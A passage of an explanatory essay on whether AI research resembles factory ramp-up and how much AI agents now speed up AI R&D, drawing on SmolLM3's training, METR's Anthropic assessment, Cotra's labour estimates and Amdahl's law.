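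The team then had to combine the code with the rest of the data. They tried five ratios of two collections of web pages, and found that 12 percent of the data could be in other languages without making the model worse at English. They limited mathematics to 3 percent because a larger share would have meant repeating the same text more than five times. English web pages made up the remaining 75 percent.

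The full run began on 384 chips, and within hours its speed collapsed. The storage system was removing parts of the training data to make room for other teams' files. The engineers copied the data onto every machine, but the speed still dropped at intervals. They reproduced the drops on a single machine, which ruled out faulty hardware, and found that the drops were worse when they planned a longer run. The fault was in the data loader, the program that feeds text to the model. They replaced it with the one from their previous model, but this loader read each document in order, so one long, low-quality file of code could fill a whole batch and disrupt training. They shuffled the data and started again.

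After about a trillion tokens, the model was doing worse than its predecessor had at the same point, despite having almost twice as many parameters. The team had tested nearly everything that differed between the two projects except how they split the new model across pairs of chips. Both halves turned out to have started from the same random numbers. The engineers found this within a day of noticing the poor scores, corrected a few lines of code, and restarted from the beginning. They described the rest of the month as "relatively uneventful".

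They ran one set of tests on the model throughout, but added others only shortly before its release. They also chatted with the model, which revealed a bug that had deleted every system message (an instruction telling an assistant how to behave) from the final-stage training data.

| Step | Closest label | Why the label is disputable |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the idea on a short run | Repetition | Nobody knew the answer, but the team ran more than 100 tests of this kind |
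| Changing the code | Setup | Here it meant editing a few settings, which is routine |
| Reading a noisy result | Repetition | Computing the scores is routine, but deciding whether to believe them isn't |
| Combining it with other data | Repetition | The method was standard, but the mixture was new |
| Scaling up | Debugging | The engineers recognised one of the faults from an earlier project |
| Completing the large run | Repetition | Machines still failed occasionally |
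| Evaluation | Repetition | Somebody had to set up each test first, and the scores missed a serious bug |

Almost everything in the table is new if that means nobody knows the answer, but most of the project was repetition, with a few intense days of debugging in the middle, if work is new only when the team lacks a procedure for it. Hugging Face's records of computing time fit the second description better. The full run took 276,480 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), or 63 percent of the total. Short tests took 26 percent, and the failed start and the debugging took 11 percent. Debugging probably took more than 11 percent of people's time, because a run that is going well needs little attention.

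### How large runs became routine

Older records show how completing a large training run became routine. When Meta trained OPT-175B, an early open model described in a 2022 paper, hardware failures forced researchers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. Meta's 2024 account of Llama 3 lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a much larger cluster. Only three interruptions in that period needed significant manual work, and software handled the rest. In 2025, the SmolLM3 team kept a spare machine loaded with the training data so they could replace a broken one immediately.

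Starting a run on thousands of machines is becoming routine too. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) reports that copying the software file by file to more than 256 machines of its Aurora supercomputer took one to two hours. A tool that packs the files together and passes them from machine to machine can supply 4,096 machines in less than 13 minutes.

These cases follow the factory pattern closely. Engineers handled the failures themselves until they knew what usually went wrong, and then wrote scripts to handle them. But these are all cases of dedicated automation, and there was never much doubt that the pattern held for that kind.

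### How researchers describe their work

Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*, written for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Four had worked on large language models at leading companies or on major open models. The interviewees described their work as a cycle of forming hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Most considered planning extremely important, but it seemed to take little time of its own. All eight said that engineering and debugging could take a lot of time.

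One of them estimated that debugging takes about 70 percent of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails to work. A researcher who spends half the week coding would then spend about 35 percent of the week debugging. Another thought that an AI system able to carry out well-defined experiments could do 60 percent of their work, while a third thought it would save only "hours or days in a multi-month project". These are rough guesses, and they depend on the person's job. The people who ran small experiments barely mentioned organising and monitoring them, but this was a major task for those involved in large training runs. One kept a big spreadsheet of planned experiments and when each was supposed to run.

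The researchers expected planning and interpreting results to be hardest to automate, and coding and debugging to be easiest. This is nearly the reverse of the factory pattern, in which machines take over production and people do the debugging. Owen's explanation is that an AI system doesn't need to be as reliable at debugging, because it is easier to verify that a fix worked, as when a program stops crashing.

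Several of the researchers pointed out that some bugs produce no error message, so the program runs normally but gives wrong results, as SmolLM3's training program did for a trillion tokens. An agent's mistakes can cause the same problem. One researcher asked what to conclude when an agent tests a new model design and reports that it failed, since either the design or the agent's code could be at fault. Another argued that researchers need to write new code themselves, because they can't debug it later without remembering the decisions they made. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators who only watch an automated process.

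These interviews are from August 2024, and AI has since progressed faster than some of the researchers expected. Six of the eight expected AI mostly to assist them over the following five years, rather than do whole tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

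OpenAI also sorted its research staff's use of coding agents by type of work. For this it used a list of more than sixty research tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which is modelled on a database of American occupations. In January 2026, staff used the agents mainly to write code for research and infrastructure. By August, they were using them more for every type of work, and use for technical help and monitoring runs had increased noticeably. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of use.

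Several OpenAI teams had been holding office hours to help colleagues whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them, which suggests that agents can debug. However, OpenAI's infrastructure is probably familiar to the agents, with documentation and a history of failures, and Gopal and Krishnan found that agents diagnose faults much better with that kind of knowledge. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

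None of this evidence replaces a study of how researchers spend their time. OpenAI counted the text its agents produced, but an agent may write thousands of words to monitor a run that a person would check at a glance. Epoch AI rated how far current systems automate each task, from 0 to 5, but didn't estimate how many hours each task takes. Owen suggested measuring researchers' time directly, for example by recording their screens.

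### Where the computing power goes

Companies' spending on computing is another indication of how much of their work is exploratory. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what three companies spent on R&D computing with the estimated cost of their models' final training runs.

| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
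|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released. The figures for the two Chinese companies come from documents they published when they listed their shares. The figure for OpenAI is less certain. According to Epoch AI, press reports put its spending at $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over an unknown number of years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which gave $2 billion of research spending in 2024. Assuming one or three years instead would make little difference, since the share of final runs would be about 12 or 8 percent.

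SmolLM3's final run took 63 percent of the project's computing time, a far larger share than OpenAI's. The SmolLM3 team was building one model from a recipe that had mostly worked before, while OpenAI was also paying for research that might lead to several future models or to none. The SmolLM3 figure also leaves out post-training, the later stage that turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant.

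The estimates show that AI companies spend much more on finding out what works than on making the final product. A chip factory that spent 90 percent of its machine time on experiments would be at the very beginning of ramp-up. But an experiment can use a lot of computing power without being hard to set up. Running the same test with 500 different settings, for example, takes very little of anybody's time. Denain and Wu point out that chips do less useful work per dollar during research than in a final run, because they sit idle between runs and while people deal with failed jobs and debug. Some of the spending on experiments is therefore a cost of debugging, but nobody has estimated how much.

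### Lambert: the last few percent

*Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 Interconnects essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that AI will speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion. Lambert estimates that more than 90 percent of the challenge in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially in achieving it without making the model worse at other things. An agent can keep adjusting a model to improve a single score, but he argues that the best researchers make many ideas work together and watch many scores at once.

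Post-training has become complicated enough to make this plausible. GLM-5, released in February 2026, went through four stages after its initial training, according to Interconnects. It learnt first from examples, then by trial and error on reasoning, on tasks for agents, and on general use. Each stage can damage what the model learnt in the one before.

Lambert also draws on his experience with AutoML, a set of methods for automatically finding good designs and settings for a model. One example is Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of past trials to choose the next one. AutoML generated great excitement while Lambert was a doctoral student, between 2017 and 2022, but he says it never changed his job. Hugging Face's researchers had a similar experience with two automated methods for choosing a mixture of training data, which they had tried in earlier projects. The methods mostly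 recommended using more of whatever data was plentiful and did no better than careful manual tests, so the SmolLM3 team chose its mixture by hand.

AutoML is dedicated automation, because someone has to specify the options and the score before the search begins. Its small effect on Lambert's work is what the factory pattern predicts. But this is weak evidence about agents, because they can write new code, look at the data and suggest a different score. Lambert expects agents to do more than AutoML did. He thinks they will automate engineering and basic research on models, including the choice of settings, but won't soon replace the best researchers.

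His point about the last few percent concerns a recipe that already works, so it is closer to the high cost of removing a machine's last errors than to ramp-up. If he is right, research would stay difficult even if agents became excellent at setup and debugging. METR (2026) looked at improvements of this kind in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Competitors had already tuned the recipe so well that each further 1 percent improvement cost roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR spent more than $10,000 on agents and estimated the agents' "expenditure horizon", its measure of how far they can usefully take such a project, at between $0 and $3,000. These preliminary results, from July 2026, suggest that the last improvements can be hard for agents even when there is only one score to improve.

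In an earlier essay, *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025), Lambert described research as messy work that depends on poking around in data and building intuition. For example, while developing a model called Tülu 3, his team found that a small dataset meant to teach it to follow instructions also improved its mathematics, which he called "a lucky find". A reader who expects a rapid intelligence explosion replied that the forecast Lambert was criticising already accounts for this messiness. It assumes AI systems that surpass people at research as a whole, including the messy parts, and allows extra time to develop them. On this view, messiness delays AI taking over research but doesn't prevent it.

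### Clark: mostly engineering

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark used public evidence to reach a very different conclusion. He put the chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help at about 60 percent by the end of 2028, and 30 percent by the end of 2027.

Clark distinguishes engineering from new ideas, and asks whether AI research is more like building with Lego or discovering general relativity. Occasionally a new idea changes the field, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the time, he writes, researchers take a system that works, make some part of it larger, see what breaks, fix it, and enlarge it again. They also run many variations of earlier experiments. He thinks AI can already automate much of the engineering, and perhaps all of it, but is less sure that it can automate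 the research.

Clark's evidence consists largely of benchmark scores.

| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a paper's results from its code (CORE-Bench) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| Machine learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
| Making a small training program run faster | 2.9 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |

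A person would need four to eight hours to make the training program four times faster. On a harder test, PostTrainBench, agents post-train small models to do well on a given benchmark. The best scored between 25 and 28 percent in April 2026, while the developers' own post-trained versions of the same models scored 51 percent.

These tests cover more of the research cycle than ordinary programming tests do, but in each one somebody has already defined the task and the measure of success. In each run of PostTrainBench, an agent tries to improve one model on one benchmark, so even a perfect score wouldn't address Lambert's objection about balancing many scores. CORE-Bench, like DeployBench, uses only work that somebody has already got running.

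In Clark's account, researchers advance the field by seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is debugging, so his view is very close to the claim that AI research is mostly ramp-up. But he disagrees that automation lags at this kind of work. People who believe AI research is largely setup and debugging can therefore expect either slow or fast automation, depending on how good they think agents are at it.

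Clark's case is weaker on new ideas. He wrote that AI could not yet invent radically new ones, and he found only modest signs of originality in mathematics, such as 13 solutions from about 700 open problems, with only one of the solutions mildly interesting. AI systems have since solved much more famous problems, so his caution is partly out of date. But a mathematical proof can be checked, while a new approach to training may need months of expensive experiments to show whether it was a good idea.

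### How well does the factory comparison fit?

AI research as a whole never reaches a steady state, because a team that has finished one model starts on another. The SmolLM3 team had a working recipe for its previous model but still had to retest everything for the new, larger one.

Even so, little of the work starts from scratch. Hugging Face advises teams to begin with a proven design and change one thing at a time. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, was based on the design of DeepSeek-V3. Chipmakers do something similar when they keep half or more of the steps from one process to the next. Some tasks also recur in every AI research project, including testing a range of settings, moving existing code to new hardware, and running standard evaluations. An agent can learn to do these tasks well even though each result is new.

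Software research also has advantages that factories lack. Engineers can copy a program exactly, return to an earlier version, and run two versions that differ in a single line. The SmolLM3 team confirmed its last bug by training the same small model with and without the suspect method. A fab can't isolate a change this way because no two batches of wafers are otherwise identical.

A failed test also usually uses little compute. Hugging Face's standard test of a change to the model's design used eight chips for a day and a half, or 288 GPU-hours. That is about 0.1 percent of the full run, and a failure didn't delay anyone else's work. A team can therefore let an agent try many things and discard most of the results, which would be ruinous on a car assembly line.

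Starting a large training run is more like starting production. Small tests don't reveal every problem, just as a process that works in a development plant may fail in a factory. Hugging Face found that teams can safely rule out a change that does harm in a small test, but a change that helps there may not help at full size. One of Owen's interviewees said that some methods work only in large models, so small tests would wrongly reject them.

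Mistakes are also far more expensive at this stage. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, a cluster that size costs about $2 million to $5 million a day, whether or not it is doing useful work. A team that can let an agent fail a hundred times on eight chips has good reason to keep experienced engineers watching the first days of a run that large.

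## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed measurement so far comes from METR, which had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

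### The doubling at Anthropic

Most of METR's public evidence is an index that Anthropic adapted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on this index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval reflects uncertainty within one method of analysis. Other ways METR analysed the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests.

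Part of the rise may also be a single jump. In April 2026 Anthropic had a new and larger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and a large model can score well above the previous trend without anyone having worked faster. A pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep also fits well. METR had argued against a jump with no change in the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches a similar view. He writes that one could argue for a jump and an unchanged trend from the public models alone, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

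Progress can also speed up for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began rising faster around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR thinks factors other than AI probably also contributed to the faster pace of late 2025, though it is confident that faster growth in training computation was not one of them. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

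If AI supplies 80 percent of an increase from 1 to 1.9, then Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, and AI multiplies that rate by about 1.6. This speed-up in progress is somewhat smaller than the headline figure but still larger than many people expected. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

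All these figures concern what METR calls well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a way to tell whether an answer is right, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. They don't cover tasks like deciding which of ten research directions deserves a month of computing time. METR is uncertain how its figures relate to broader ability, and Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own measurements. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters here because a new process is often hard to get working when nobody knows what a correct result looks like.

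### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed in the report that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR also published no separate speed-ups for the different stages of training, so outsiders can't tell whether getting a new training method running has sped up as much as repeating an old one.

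*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If unautomated setup and debugging were already severely slowing Anthropic down, METR would probably have found that. But Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding, and METR wrote that much of the evidence it couldn't show had several plausible interpretations.

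Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

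Anthropic's estimate is close to METR's. In the public version of its August risk report, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

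The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. The threshold applies when capabilities advance at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

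### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more, since progress also needs computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates from the doubling that AI has sped up research labour roughly tenfold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

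Cotra treats an AI system's capability as the product of the computation used to train it and the efficiency of its software. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose software and computation each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while computation still contributes one, software must contribute three, so software progress has to triple. If software had instead contributed two units out of three, doubling the total to six would require software to contribute five, or 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra's own estimate of the increase in software progress is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

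The next step concerns how researchers improve software. They need both their own labour and experiment compute (computing power for testing ideas), and Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important:

software progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute growing as before, doubling software progress takes about four times the labour, and tripling it takes about nine times. The formula is a simple form of the Cobb-Douglas function used in economics. It assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce compute, although it takes more and more labour to do so.

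Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find, since faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. As an invented example, suppose that each year's worth of progress at the old rate makes the next year's worth take 40 percent more labour, and that companies used to cover this exactly by hiring. In a year at double speed, the labour needed for the same amount of progress rises by 96 percent while hiring still adds only 40 percent, so AI has to supply the rest. A labour speed-up of seven at the start of the year would have to reach about ten by the end to keep the pace. Cotra's estimate of ten is high partly for this reason, and she calls it very uncertain.

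The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The table applies her first two steps to several possible progress speed-ups and omits the allowance for harder ideas.

| Progress speed-up from AI | Labour speed-up if software would supply half of progress without AI | Labour speed-up if it would supply two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 1.6 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 25 | 16 |

If METR's 80 percent is right and AI multiplies progress by 1.6, AI speeds up labour by a factor of four or five, or perhaps six or seven if ideas are getting harder to find. These estimates also depend on how much labour is assumed to contribute relative to experiments. Cotra's formula, which counts labour as half of research, requires about six times the labour to make software improve 2.5 times as fast. If labour counted for 60 percent, it would take just under five times the labour, and if it counted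 for 40 percent, about ten times.

An index based on well-specified tests may also exaggerate the progress that researchers care about, and each step of the calculation magnifies the error. Cotra's formula treats the whole gain as the result of faster labour. If agents also help researchers choose better experiments and learn more from each one, the same progress requires a smaller labour speed-up. But unless experiment compute suddenly became much more plentiful, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that researchers whose progress doubled because of AI must be working more than twice as fast.

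Cotra uses "a labour speed-up of ten" to mean roughly that each researcher thinks, reads and types ten times as fast. This differs from giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. They have to divide up the work and keep each other informed.

### What the researchers report

Cotra's figure happens to match informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say internal models make them about 12 times faster. When the company earlier cited a fourfold speed-up from Mythos, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research was unconvinced. Its post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the figure to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff worked without any AI but got four hours of work done in every hour, and calls a speed-up that large very unlikely.

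Surveys elsewhere give lower numbers. In May, METR (2026) published a survey on AI use in which the typical participant reported working three times as fast, but participants said the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Speed and value can differ because people can use AI to finish many extra tasks that aren't worth much. Participants estimated that AI increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and predicted a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. METR expected even the reported changes in value to be somewhat exaggerated.

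It is unclear how large a speed-up the growth in lines of code implies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa nevertheless calculated that, under standard economic models, the rise implies a labour speed-up of more than two times from coding agents alone. He assumed that each line is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, which would be false if agents write twice as many lines to do the same job. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

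METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to support the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected that the survey had too few participants, that the answer options were too coarse, and that the wording of the questions may have influenced participants. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because other evidence supported it, including METR's own tests of the model.

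The same survey is equally poor evidence of a large speed-up. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. The staff who report a 12-fold speed-up use much better models, but they are still guessing how long their work would have taken without AI. Somebody who hasn't written a training program by hand for a year may no longer be able to estimate that well.

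### Setup and debugging

These estimates combine starting something new with repeating something that already works, so separating the two requires looking at particular tasks. Anthropic has published two relevant measurements. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These tasks test ramp-up better than most because the agent has to work out part of the task itself. If automation only worked after people had spelled out every step, scores on such tasks should have stayed low.

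The other is the test that Clark cited, in which Claude made a small training program run 52 times faster. This involves a lot of debugging, because many changes that should make a program faster break it or slow it down. But the program works from the start, and the agent can check each change by timing it. The result shows that agents can search for improvements very effectively when they can test each one quickly and reliably. An engineer who wants to know whether a new training method will still help in a model a hundred times larger has no such test.

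OpenAI published figures on its own research in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model to produce answers). Without help, they finished 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

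The contrast between run checks and inference code is consistent with the factory pattern, in which machines handle routine work and people handle what is new, since checks on a training run change little from day to day. But writing inference code is probably also harder than checking a run, for people as well as agents, so novelty may not explain the gap. Checking runs is also part of ramp-up, because it is how engineers discover that a new run has gone wrong. An agent that gets one check in five wrong can give a useful first warning, but it can't yet be the only monitor on a cluster that costs millions of dollars a day.

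In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the OpenAI figures, along with some from Google, to argue that public benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real research. He compares time horizons, here the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, Naam gets a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September. That is 133 times his central estimate for agents working inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes). When he compares benchmark and internal horizons for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

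An agent can have a horizon of 12 minutes and still finish nearly half of all tasks that last two to four hours, if length isn't what usually stops it. Some short tasks may depend on a fact that only one engineer knows, while some long ones consist of many easy steps. Real work also includes requests that are badly described or impossible, which benchmark designers normally remove. If a quarter of a company's requests can't be fulfilled as written, no agent or person can reach 80 percent success. Naam responds to the objection about impossible tasks, and to another that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. His comparison shows at least that a company can't use an agent's benchmark score to predict how often the agent will succeed on the company's own problems.

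METR reached a related conclusion when it updated its tests in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

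Designing a new test is a good example of work at the start of a process. The designer has to find something worth measuring and foresee how a model might score well without having the ability being tested. A program can confirm that the test runs, but not that it measures anything interesting. The result is more surprising because failed designs are easy to discard, so the researchers would presumably have been pleased to find one good idea among many bad ones.

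Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, attributes this to how developers train models, which is largely by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This works well for coding and mathematics, where a computer can mark millions of answers, but badly where success is vague or takes months to confirm. If this explanation is right, agents will tend to be weakest where Bohn's engineers struggled, when an experiment doesn't give a clear answer.

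Tests are also becoming less informative for the most capable models. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic lowered its confidence in its August estimate because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models score so high that further improvement hardly shows. A model that rises from 94 to 97 percent has halved its errors but gained only three points, so saturation can hide acceleration. It also leaves tests of judgement and people's opinions of their own work as the remaining evidence, and both are harder to score.

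### Who does what now

The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and METR give similar accounts of the current division of labour. The table combines these accounts with the test results above.

| Part of the work | What agents do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to try | Propose and test ideas in some projects | Set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue |
| Setting up | Write most of the code, install software and repair infrastructure | Write the most complex code and step in on many longer tasks |
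| Debugging | Fix faults when a test can confirm the repair | Decide whether a bad result comes from the idea or from a mistake in testing it |
| Large training runs | Watch the run and report problems | Decide whether to enlarge, pause or stop it |
| Evaluation | Run and analyse existing tests | Design useful new tests and judge what the results mean |

The claim that automation lags during ramp-up is already false as a general rule for AI research. Companies hand experiments to agents before the experiments work. Agents often write the first version of the code, run it, find out why it crashed and try again, which is the kind of work that people kept for themselves in car factories and chip plants. Because agents are easy to instruct, setup costs and unwritten procedures should be less of an obstacle, and they do seem to matter much less than they did for robots.

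There is more support for the narrower claim that people still make most of the decisions that nobody can check quickly. These decisions are especially common at the start of a project. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life". When a new training method fails, it may need a small correction or it may be a bad idea, and finding out which can take weeks of experiments. Agents can run those experiments, but a person usually decides when to abandon the method.

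Some of this division is a choice. OpenAI wants people to decide whether to deploy a system, and would presumably still want this if an agent decided just as well. A company may also keep engineers on a large run because mistakes are expensive, even if an agent would make no more of them. The table therefore reflects what agents are allowed to do as well as what they can do, so it may underestimate their ability.

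AI is also quickly getting better at loosely specified work. Claude's score on Anthropic's least-specified tasks rose from about a quarter to about three quarters in six months, and OpenAI aims to move beyond what it calls an intern to an automated AI researcher by March 2028. AISI warns that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure what AI can do. If agents also learn to make the decisions that can't be checked, companies may first notice when their own research speeds up, because nobody has a good test for that ability.

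## How much can a slow remainder of human work hold back the whole?

AI agents now do much of the setup and debugging in AI research, but people still do some of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days. How much this remaining work slows research depends on its share of all the work and on whether researchers can avoid it.

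### Amdahl's law for research labour

Suppose a project takes one unit of researchers' time, and AI makes a share f of the work s times faster. The rest of the work, 1 − f, takes as long as before, while the faster part now takes f/s. By Amdahl's law, the whole project speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes 70 percent of the work 20 times faster, the project takes 0.3 + 0.035 = 0.335 of its old time, so the speed-up is about 3. At 90 percent, the speed-up is about 6.9. Even if AI did its share instantly, the speed-ups would be only 3.3 and 10. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to AI-assisted work in general and treats the novel part of a task as the part that AI can't speed up.

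The formula can also be used to calculate how much of the work can have stayed at its old speed, given the overall speed-up. If AI has sped up research labour tenfold, as Cotra estimates, that share is at most 10 percent, because otherwise the unchanged work alone would take more than a tenth of the original time. For a speed-up of three, which the typical participant in METR's survey reported, the limit is a third. Kwa guessed in July that overall progress would double when researchers worked about 3.5 times as fast, which implies a limit of about 29 percent.

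One researcher Owen interviewed estimated that somebody who codes for half the week spends about 35 percent of the week debugging. If AI had not made any of that debugging faster, the labour speed-up could not exceed 2.9. A speed-up of four or ten is therefore possible only if AI has made debugging faster too, or if debugging took less time than estimated.

The limit depends on the slow work's share of the hours a project used to take, which may differ greatly from its share of researchers' time now. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, and AI makes everything 20 times faster except for 5.3 hours of difficult debugging. The project now takes about 10 hours, and more than half of that is debugging. A researcher who spends half of each day on bugs that no agent can fix might still work ten times as fast as before.

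### The same work, or more of it?

*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists a fixed division between work that can be sped up and work that can't among the law's assumptions. AI changes that division, because people do more of whatever becomes easier. In an early survey of its own staff, Anthropic found that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude was work they wouldn't otherwise have done.

Gustafson's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* offers as a counterpoint to Amdahl's, gives how much more work people can do in the same time. Suppose a researcher still spends 30 percent of the week on slow work and the other 70 percent on work that AI has made 20 times faster. In one week the researcher does what used to take 14.3 weeks, compared with Amdahl's figure of about 3, but nearly all the extra output is routine.

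The extra work may not be worth much. Kwa considers the possibility that AI speeds up coding most, by more than 20 times, on code that nobody would have written before, and that this code is only 5 to 20 percent as valuable as normal code. If the extra routine work in the example is worth a tenth as much as the original work, the value of the researcher's week rises by a factor of 2.3, less than Amdahl's law gives for doing the old mix of work faster.

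Amdahl's law also assumes that the parts follow one another. If they overlap, the overall speedup can be smaller than the law predicts. Suppose one group spends six months setting up each project while another spends six months running the previous one, so that together they finish a project every six months. If AI makes only the second group faster, they still finish one every six months, unless people from the second group can help with setup.

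### Repeated ramp-ups

A factory ramps up once for each new process, but a research team goes through something like a ramp-up with every project. Suppose each project takes six months of setup and debugging, then six months of routine work.

| Speed-up in setup | Speed-up in routine work | Months per project | Projects in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12 | 10 |
| None | 20 times | 6.3 | 19 |
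| None | Instant | 6 | 20 |
| 3 times | 20 times | 2.3 | 52 |
| 6 times | 20 times | 1.3 | 92 |

Once routine work is 20 times faster, making it instant would save only nine more days per project, while making setup three times faster would save four months. How long a project takes therefore soon depends almost entirely on the speed of setup. If the same six months of setup came before nine and a half years of routine work, as they might in a factory, speeding up only the routine work 20 times would still make the whole process about ten times faster.

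To finish projects ten times as fast, the team in the example has to complete each one in 1.2 months. Routine work takes 0.3 months of that, so setup has to be nearly seven times faster than it was. For a speed-up of four, setup has to be about 2.2 times faster. If setup really was half of AI research, then AI has already made it considerably faster, even on the lower estimates of today's labour speed-up.

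### When cheap work can replace slow work

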